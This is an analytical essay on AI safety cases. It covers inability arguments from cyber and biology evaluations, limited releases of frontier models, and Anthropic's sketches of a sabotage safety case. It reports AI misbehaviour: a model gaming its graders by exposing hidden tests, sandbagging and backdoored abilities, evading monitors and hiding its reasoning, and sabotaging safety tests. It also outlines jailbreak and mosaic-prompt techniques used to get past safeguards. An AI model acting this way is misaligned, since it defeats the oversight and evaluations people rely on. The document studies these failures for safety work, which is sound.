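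The most telling criticism concerns how people argue for the approach. They cite closed, well-understood domains such as railways or software to show that it is feasible, but cite the need for guarantees about powerful general-purpose AI to show that it is important. These are mostly different systems, and success with the first kind does not imply success with the second.

Supporters largely concede this for chatbots. They say natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety, and that Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build a safe chatbot. They want instead to keep a dangerous AI contained and use it for narrow tasks whose results people can verify, such as managing a power grid. Many such tasks could add up to a lot, but critics have asked how much economically valuable work they would cover. ARIA's move from physical systems to cybersecurity suggests that, for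 now, the approach would mostly cover software.

### What the approach covers

The approach works best where people can describe the relevant part of the world and agree on what must not happen. Software with a clear purpose meets both conditions, as do some machines whose physics is well understood. Power grids and supply chains are plausible later candidates, because their quantities can be measured and planners can leave a margin for error.

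A general assistant fails on both counts, and allowing for every possible human reaction makes matters worse. For a pedestrian, it is enough to assume that she may walk in any direction at up to some speed, because the car can keep clear of everywhere she could reach. The equivalent assumption for a reader is that she may do anything at all after reading an answer. Some of those actions would be terrible, so the gatekeeper would have to block every answer. It could let answers through only if the world model specified which words lead people to do which things, and nobody has a theory of psychology that could support a proof about this.

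A gatekeeper could still limit what an assistant does with its tools. For example, a bank might let an assistant prepare payments but use a small verified program to block any payment that exceeds £500 or goes to an account the customer hasn't approved. The developer could prove before release that the program enforces these rules for any model and any prompt. But the assistant could persuade the customer that a stranger's account is safe, and she could then approve it.

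## The inability argument: showing that a model is too weak to do serious harm

The developer of a weak model can argue that nobody could cause a catastrophe with it, even after removing every safeguard. This is simpler than relying on a gatekeeper to restrain a model that could do damage. Most people already accept an inability argument for GPT-2. Anyone can download it, and it has no refusal training, but it struggles to stay on one subject for a page, so nobody expects it to help build a biological weapon.

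If a model lacks an ability, no prompt can bring it out, so the tester doesn't need to search 10^500 possible prompts for a bad one. A short list of catastrophic acts can serve as the specification, so nobody has to define harm in general. The developer also doesn't need to know who will use the model later, because neither a hospital nor a criminal could get it to do anything on the list.

It is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One success shows that the model has it, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted the model poorly, stopped too early or left out a tool.

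### From a feared harm to a test task

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps of an inability argument. The developer first names the outcomes it can't accept, such as terrorists building a biological weapon. A red team then works out how someone could use the model to bring each one about, assuming that its weights are public and its safeguards are gone. Nobody can safely test the real act, so for each strategy the red team designs a proxy task that a model must be able to do if it can carry out the strategy. For the biological weapon, the paper's example is answering more than half of a set of questions on the subject correctly. To find out whether a model could earn money and spread across the internet on its own, a tester might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

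The developer then trains the model to do the proxy tasks, and the argument continues only if the model still fails. The developer must also argue that the training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that the model won't gain the ability later in the period the case covers, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the people the developer is worried about.

### A novice attacking a water company

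Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked through these steps for cyberattacks. They come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). They advise examining the attacks that need the least skill, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

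One branch of their argument concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, who understands computers but not security and has up to $1,000 and a few weeks to spend. The target is critical infrastructure, which includes water and power companies. The fear is that the model will let the analyst attack as well as an "apprentice" with one to three years' experience in security. Each claim rests on the one below it:

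1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
2. The model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level at finding and exploiting flaws in infrastructure.
3. On two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, the model scores below the apprentice line.
4. The testers ran the tasks correctly and got the best out of the model.

The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. A program can mark them by checking whether the player has found the string. To draw the apprentice line, the developer needs to know how well analysts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only web search to help them.

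Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts solve 20% of the tasks, apprentices solve 45% and the model on its own solves 25%. The model scores well below the apprentices, but an analyst using it can solve whatever either of them could solve alone. If their successes are independent, the analyst and model together solve 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40% of the tasks, and an analyst who spots the model's mistakes might do better. Goemans and colleagues therefore want developers to consider several test settings. In some the model works alone, and in others a person steers it. The most realistic and most expensive setting has volunteers attempt the tasks with and without the model.

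### Where the branch can break

The red team may miss a route to harm. Goemans and colleagues separate conventional attacks, which experts can list and test, from novel ones that only AI would make possible. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they rely on watching how people use the model after release, revising the safety case if something new turns up, and withdrawing the model in an emergency. For these attacks, the template no longer depends on the model being weak. They admit that the harm could come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. The template also measures only gains in skill, so it would not count the added harm from a model that let an experienced criminal attack a thousand companies instead of ten. Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to later work.

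A proxy task can be a poor stand-in for the real attack. Failing the task has to imply failing at the attack, so the task should be something any successful attacker could do. A model might fail puzzles about obsolete encryption and still be very good at guessing passwords. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model is bad at.

The testers may also fail to bring out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. They can rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it on worked examples of the task. Clymer and colleagues call training on examples the gold standard, because a model that still fails after training on correct solutions probably can't do the task that way. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence of inability, since it can only reward good behaviour that the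 model happens to produce. Training on examples can still mislead testers if there are too few of them, or if the model could do the task by a method they don't show. A hostile government might also train the model on a private collection of software flaws that the testers have never seen.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the science of elicitation as young. Techniques improve too quickly for anyone to write a fixed list of sufficient steps, and stronger elicitation usually costs more. A developer could also make its model look weak by training it to do badly on the tests and hiding the ability behind a backdoor. In principle, a model could hold back by itself, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but the later evidence of evaluation awareness makes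 it harder to dismiss.

A model that is too weak to do serious harm at release may become stronger later through better tools or retraining. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that can't develop a biological weapon until it learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. They propose a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of the task. If a model can't exploit a simple flaw even with hints, better tools probably won't turn it into an expert hacker within a year.

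Doubts about the separate claims also accumulate. A developer that is 95% confident in each of these four points can be only about 81% confident in the whole branch, if the doubts are independent. The chance of catastrophe is lower than the remaining 19%, since somebody would still have to attack and succeed, but 19% is far above the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Goemans and colleagues decided not to set a numerical limit, because tying test scores to one would suggest a precision that nobody has.

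### How much the tester spends

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on a task, and the cap can determine the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gave the same models increasingly large budgets. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's main set of cyber challenges only after using 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the longest task that leading models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

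AISI found that tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those matter most to an inability argument. If a model's score is still rising when the tester stops, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. More computing power does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget, probably because a model can check whether a program runs but not whether its medical advice is right.

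An attacker with little money can afford a large token budget. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the data analyst with $1,000 could pay for eleven attempts. An attempt cost $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

### Thirty-two steps

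That simulated attack, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who capped attempts at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more tokens.

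In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps in one simulation. Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. Two equally good versions would differ by at least as much as the old and new versions did about a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the new version also finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. A developer that had argued in April that Mythos Preview was too weak to attack industrial systems would have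 had to drop the argument in May, although the model's name had not changed. A safety case therefore has to identify the exact weights tested.

The simulations are easier than real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Failing an easy test is still good evidence for an inability argument, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is very unlikely to take over a defended one. If a model passes, the test no longer supports the argument, but it also doesn't show that the model is dangerous in the real world.

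The novice branch of the argument no longer holds either. The Decoder reports that every leading model has fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. A developer can't claim that its model is below apprentice level if the model solves every task used to define that level. The developer would need harder proxy tasks and a reason to believe that failing them would still show the model is safe.

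Evaluators are also running out of harder tasks. The longest challenge in AISI's main set would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted.

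### From "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models against its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules on dangerous abilities. In February 2026 it treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. OpenAI defines the next level, "Critical", as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

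OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released before the end of summer, as High. In August it said that it could not rule out Critical for its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and said that it would at first give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI could therefore no longer argue, as it could for Sol, that its model was too weak for the worst cyberattacks.

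OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, explains that the rating means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside security company Irregular, describes a meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets. Irregular did not see Astra succeed against fully hardened targets.

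These accounts may be compatible, since "well-protected" can mean several things and OpenAI's threshold doesn't require a model to breach every target. But a developer arguing for inability could quote only Irregular's last finding. Most real targets are not fully hardened, so failing against the best-defended ones would not show that a model is too weak to do serious harm.

### "Cannot rule out" in biology

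An inability argument can fail before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, and it had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 could give such help. In July OpenAI similarly applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web. It had planned these safeguards for systems that could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so.

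These decisions put the burden of proof where advocates of prove-first release want it, because doubt counted against the model. The two companies still released the models, but with more safeguards. They then had to defend the claim that the safeguards would prevent serious harm, instead of the claim that the models were too weak to cause it.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a definite rating within a month. Reaching a definite rating takes longer in biology, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network but can't let a volunteer make a real pathogen. Written tests are also limited, since a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

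Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices to measure directly whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them with laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Some participants had AI models to help them, and the rest had only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all the tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

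Nine successes are too few to be good evidence that AI doesn't help novices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. When they pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI making a novice anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

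An inability argument depends on the top of that interval, because a developer has to show that even the largest plausible improvement would be harmless. It isn't obvious that 2.62 would be. Gains on separate steps can also multiply. An improvement of 1.4 times on each of five steps would make the whole job more than five times as likely to succeed, although the trial's overall result shows no sign of this. The trial also took so long to arrange and analyse that companies had replaced the models before anyone could use the results.

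### A test with three answers

Sometimes a test supports no conclusion about a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

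| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

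Counting cheating as failure makes sense for estimating how useful the model will be, but in a safety case it understates the model's abilities, because breaking into the marking system is a skill that the developer would like to show the model doesn't have. A cautious developer would have to use the highest figure, which in this case has no known upper limit.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement seems sensible, but it rests partly on OpenAI's own figures. It also assumes that Sol did not depart sharply from the trend, which a safety test is supposed to check.

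OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's report. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on private information. METR asks readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### A claim with an expiry date

The argument still works for some harms. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had not reached its CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had stopped making this argument about novices and known weapons with Opus 4, more than a year earlier. As models improve, developers can use the argument only for increasingly extreme harms. Clymer and colleagues expected this and rated the argument weak for very powerful systems. They thought an AI that could do half of all mental work would probably have some of the abilities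 that the tests look for.

An inability argument about a particular model can fail in two ways. The argument may be sound until someone invents a tool that makes the model more capable, or a tester may find that the model had the ability all along, so the argument was never sound. Putting an expiry date on the argument protects people only against new tools.

Suppose a developer believes that its model would become dangerous if it could do tasks that take an expert eight hours. It tests the model with 2.5 million tokens per task and measures a horizon of two hours. The horizon would have to double twice to reach eight hours. At AISI's February rate of 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about nine months, so the developer sets its safety case to expire in nine months. AISI's rate describes progress across successive models, so applying it to one model with better tools is a guess, though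 a plausible one. Then a user gives the same model 50 million tokens, at an extra cost of perhaps $40, and its horizon turns out to be 14 hours. The safety case was wrong from the day the developer signed it, because the model could already do tasks longer than eight hours.

If testers have done the elicitation well, a short-lived inability argument can still be useful. A developer that keeps the weights private can repeat the tests every few months, before the argument expires, and withdraw the model if it fails. Retesting is necessary because an inability argument covers a model together with everything people can attach to it, which keeps changing. The ACAS Xu proofs did not need this, because they concern fixed networks and stay true regardless of later inventions.

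The baseline for the argument can also change. Goemans and colleagues compare a novice who has the model with a novice who has only a web search. If free models become good at hacking, a developer might say that novices can already use those models, so one more adds nothing to what they can do. That could be true, but accepting this reasoning would allow a company to release a dangerous model because another company had released one first.

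The inability argument has to hold indefinitely for an open-weight model, because anyone can keep improving the model after release. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when AISI published its comparison in July. It did about as well on short tasks as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, and got about as far as Opus 4.5 on the 32-step task "The Last Ones". AISI made no special effort to bring out GLM-5.2's full ability, and its developer can't recall it if someone later gets it through all 32 steps.

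## Release under limits: Claude Fable and Mythos, and GPT-6 Astra

If a model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer can still use bounded deployment and claim only that the model is safe for certain users and uses, with certain safeguards. Aviation regulators similarly certify an aeroplane up to a stated weight and altitude, and for icy conditions only if the manufacturer has shown that it can fly safely in them. The manufacturer does not have to prove that the aeroplane is safe for manoeuvres outside its certification, such as flying upside down.

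### The operating domain that a chatbot lacks

Self-driving car engineers call such a set of conditions an operating domain, such as dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, argues that nobody can assess a system's risk without a defined operating domain, and that general-purpose models don't have one.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it uses. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. The two safety cases would have little in common, even though the robot is the same. One of the three also advised on an electric motor that carmakers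 could fit in several arrangements. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that safety is not a property of a model, because harm depends on context, as with the advice about cleaning products that give off toxic gas. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, extend the point to biological weapons. In their view, a model that explains how to make one can't cause that harm on its own, because a reader must also want to hurt people and have the means to use the explanation.

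This is convincing for a model that only writes text, but less so for an agent, which may find and attack a target without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Some facts about a model also matter wherever it runs, such as how often it can write a working attack on a web browser. Risk seems to depend on both the model's abilities and its setting, so a developer that can't reduce an ability can still control the setting.

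Bounded deployment is an attempt to give a general-purpose model an operating domain. A self-driving car's operating domain lists the conditions in which it may drive, and it may not drive in any others. AI developers usually list the forbidden uses instead. Anthropic and OpenAI list what the public may not do with their strongest models and allow everything else, including any dangerous use they forgot to list.

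### One model in two forms

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

That release, on 9 June 2026, was one set of weights under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went only to Project Glasswing, a group of vetted partners that defend important software. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which came with extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden uses. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on rival frontier models.

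For cybersecurity, a probe reads the model's internal activity during every request. If the probe flags something suspicious, a separate language model reviews the conversation and helps decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the app tells the user.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 simplifies what Anthropic has to show. Opus 4.8 was already public, so if the classifiers catch every cyber request, a hacker gets no help from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 didn't already provide. Fable 5's safety then depends on whether the classifiers fire and whether Opus 4.8 was safe to release. Without the classifiers, the difference between the models is large. Mythos 5 wrote a full working attack on the engine that runs scripts in Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

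On ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known browser flaws into attacks, the classifiers fired in 407 of 410 runs, after 27 steps on average. But the benchmark's tasks are not disguised. Anthropic relied on red-teaming for evidence about people who try to hide what they are doing.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours; later, some multi-step malicious work, but no reliable way to complete a long task |
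| Entrants in a private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Entrants in a public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

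By the rule of three, 2,000 failed submissions are consistent with a success rate of up to about one in 670. Contest entrants also had a harder job than real attackers, because they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. AISI had not finished testing when Anthropic released the model.

Anthropic expects the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts, and calls breaking them extremely difficult but not impossible. This is a modest claim about how much effort an attack takes. The evidence supports it fairly well, and the need for days of expert work would deter most novices.

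Anthropic says that a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of using the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't think such states are prioritizing this, and it still rates the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty.

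The case for Mythos 5 differs because it depends mostly on who the partners are. They have to use the model for defence and keep their access to themselves, and no jailbreak test can measure whether they will.

### Nineteen days offline

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order required it to cut off foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) describes a 19-day global suspension that the Department of Commerce ordered on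 national security grounds.

Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's method had exposed none of the abilities the classifiers exist to protect.

Part of the company's explanation is what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that a user who gets past the outer edge of the margin reaches only routine work. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than ever before. By the company's account, Amazon got into the margin but not past it.

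The comparison with weaker models is a good test, and the explanation is plausible. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary coding more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both were extraordinarily strong.

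Anthropic had never claimed that its safeguards were unbreakable, so the bypass didn't contradict anything it had published, but the government acted anyway. The two had not agreed beforehand on what sort of failure would matter, and a bounded safety claim is hard to use without such an agreement. An aeroplane's certificate is clearer because everybody knows what it means to exceed the maximum weight.

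Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily somebody could find it. This would help, though the scores will involve a lot of judgement.

Anthropic has also moved the boundary. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, explains that any user may now ask the public model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The model still refuses to do this for compiled programs, because attackers are less likely to have the source. The new permission is close to what Amazon had coaxed out of Fable 5 in June. The change may well be right, because defenders need to find their own bugs. Over the same period, the ability that the classifiers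 restrict grew, and Mythos 5.1 wrote a working Firefox attack in 98% of attempts. Evidence about the June boundary is therefore of little use for judging the September one, and Anthropic had to test again.

### Astra and its levels of access

Two days after rating GPT-6 Astra as Critical, OpenAI released it with different abilities for different users. The broadly released version reviews code and writes patches but refuses tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the "alpha testers" with full cyber access include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. A programme called Daybreak Blue is meant to extend this access to more defenders.

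OpenAI's framework required it to judge that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI broke this into two requirements. The safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. They must also catch and contain harmful, unauthorised actions by the model.

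For the first requirement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a fairer measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts by an attacker that adapts to its answers. Astra did better on this measure than earlier models.

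OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers used in the released product, so they measure only the model's refusals. If the classifiers stopped 99% of whatever got past the refusals, and the two layers failed independently, about one jailbreak prompt in 1,200 would succeed. McDermid and colleagues suggest that AI developers adopt common-mode failure analysis from engineering, which looks for a single cause that defeats several protections at once. Without such an analysis, nobody knows whether the right figure is nearer one in 1,200 or one in twelve.

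Monitoring is the main protection behind the second requirement, and some of the evidence about it is worse for Astra than for its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details in it. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that told it to. But it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, so the release may be safer overall. Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

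### Where the limits give way

The simplest way around the limits on a deployment is a universal jailbreak. AISI found one for GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released before Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Finding it took about six hours of red-teaming, according to Digital Today. AISI has found no jailbreak this broad for Fable 5, but it warned that the time it spent on Fable does not show how Fable's safeguards compare with those of other models.

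A user can also get help without ever making a forbidden request. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete working exploit. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into pieces that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they got an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. They never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Such requests are the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues described. Anthropic replies that the weaker model took the critical steps and would probably have done as well without help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but Anthropic gives no test of that expectation.

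Limits on users depend on knowing who the users are. A vetted company may have thousands of employees, and a thief needs only one of their passwords. In the June suspension, Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, which showed how little a developer may know about the general public. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more for accounts it considers higher risk. That should catch people who have already behaved suspiciously, but a patient attacker can open a new account or take over an innocent one.

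Products built on a model can also loosen the limits on its release. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 is restricted to vetted users, but the model also powers Claude Security, which any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use. Claude Security scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Of these releases, it comes closest to having a real operating domain, because customers can't use it for anything else. It also gives a much larger group some of the restricted ability. A customer who uploaded stolen code would presumably get a list of its flaws, unless the product checks who owns the code.

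Products by other companies are even harder to cover. When a classifier blocks a request made through Fable 5's programming interface, the outside developer's software determines what happens next, and it may retry the request. By the end of September, OpenAI itself had added "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra, to the system card it had published for Astra's launch. Tests on conversations provide less evidence about an agent that works unattended for weeks.

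A developer can try to fix all of these weaknesses. But if it publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce any limits, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June only because it held all the authorised copies.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for hacking, open models would have matched Mythos Preview by about August and Fable 5's hidden abilities by October. The estimate is an average and may be wrong for any particular skill, but it suggests that access limits delay the spread of an ability by months rather than years. Defenders such as Glasswing partners can use those months to patch flaws before attackers have similar models.

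The progress of open models also affects the proposed jailbreak scale. Its first criterion compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so the same jailbreak of Fable will score lower as open models improve. That is a sensible way to judge what Fable adds, but a falling score does not mean that the public is safer.

### What a limited release can teach

A small release shows a developer how often the safeguards block legitimate work, how the model behaves on long tasks in real systems, and which bugs to fix first. OpenAI told Fortune that it would monitor the alpha testers' experience and widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

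A developer learns much less about attackers from a limited release, because it chooses testers who aren't attackers. The release also covers relatively few requests. Suppose a hundred organisations each send a thousand requests a day for three months without a catastrophe. By the rule of three, those nine million requests support a failure rate below one in three million for the kinds of request that defenders send. A chat service with a billion requests a day handles nine million in 13 minutes, and many of those will be kinds that defenders don't send.

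Wider release can also create risks that a limited release could not have shown. When Anthropic made Fable 5 public, it added to its assessment the risks that the model might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. It listed its ability to monitor use at outside organisations as only a weak protection against either risk. It judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, mainly because the model showed little sign of having goals of its own. It raised that rating to low with Fable 5.1 in September, citing uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cyber evaluations.

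The lessons of a limited release apply to the model that people used. Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview throughout the spring, but the public got the weights of Mythos 5, a new and somewhat stronger model. OpenAI used the same model for Astra's limited and wider releases, but the limited stage was short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported on launch day that paying ChatGPT customers would get access "in the coming days".

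A developer that wanted this stage to count as evidence could keep the weights fixed, include hired attackers among the early users, and publish in advance the findings that would stop the wider release. It could also wait for the attackers to finish. AISI was still adapting its attack on Fable 5 when Anthropic launched, and thought the attack might yet succeed on long tasks. A few more weeks would have shown more about whether it could, but would have used up a noticeable part of a four-month lead.

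## Safety cases for models able to do harm: Anthropic's sketches and OpenAI's training rules

Access limits such as those on Fable 5 and Astra deal mainly with dangerous users. A capable model might also do harm that nobody asked for, or behave well only when its inputs look like a test. If a developer can't argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm in these ways, it has to show that the model won't try or that any attempt would fail.

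In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of a safety case, in the post where it calls a mathematical guarantee "probably infeasible". None of them contains the bound on risk that Anthropic hopes for in the post, because nobody yet had the evidence to put numbers on the steps of the argument. Anthropic thought that none of the sketches fully dealt with the risk, and published them partly to find out what research a real safety case would need.

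### A model that might sabotage its own tests

The sketches concern an imaginary developer whose model has done too well on tests of dangerous abilities and sabotage for anyone to rule out a catastrophe. The model might slip hidden flaws into the software it writes for a company, or hide an ability until after release. If the developer uses it to grade safety tests, it might let a dangerous model through, possibly a version of itself. Developers usually rule out bad behaviour by testing, but this model might be able to undermine the tests.

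One sketch tries to avoid the problem by looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers can break a network's activity into features, recurring patterns that often match a concept people recognise. The developer searches for features linked to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. A weaker model, which showed no such ability to sabotage, labels all the features, and researchers check which ones become active when they instruct the main model to misbehave. They then pick out the high-concern features, such as one for intending to carry out a harmful plan, which should almost never become active in innocent use.

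The developer then argues for three claims:

1. The model can't sabotage anything without activating a high-concern feature. When one becomes active, software ends the session, and staff investigate if the user's privacy agreement allows it. After more than a handful of these alarms, the developer withdraws the model.
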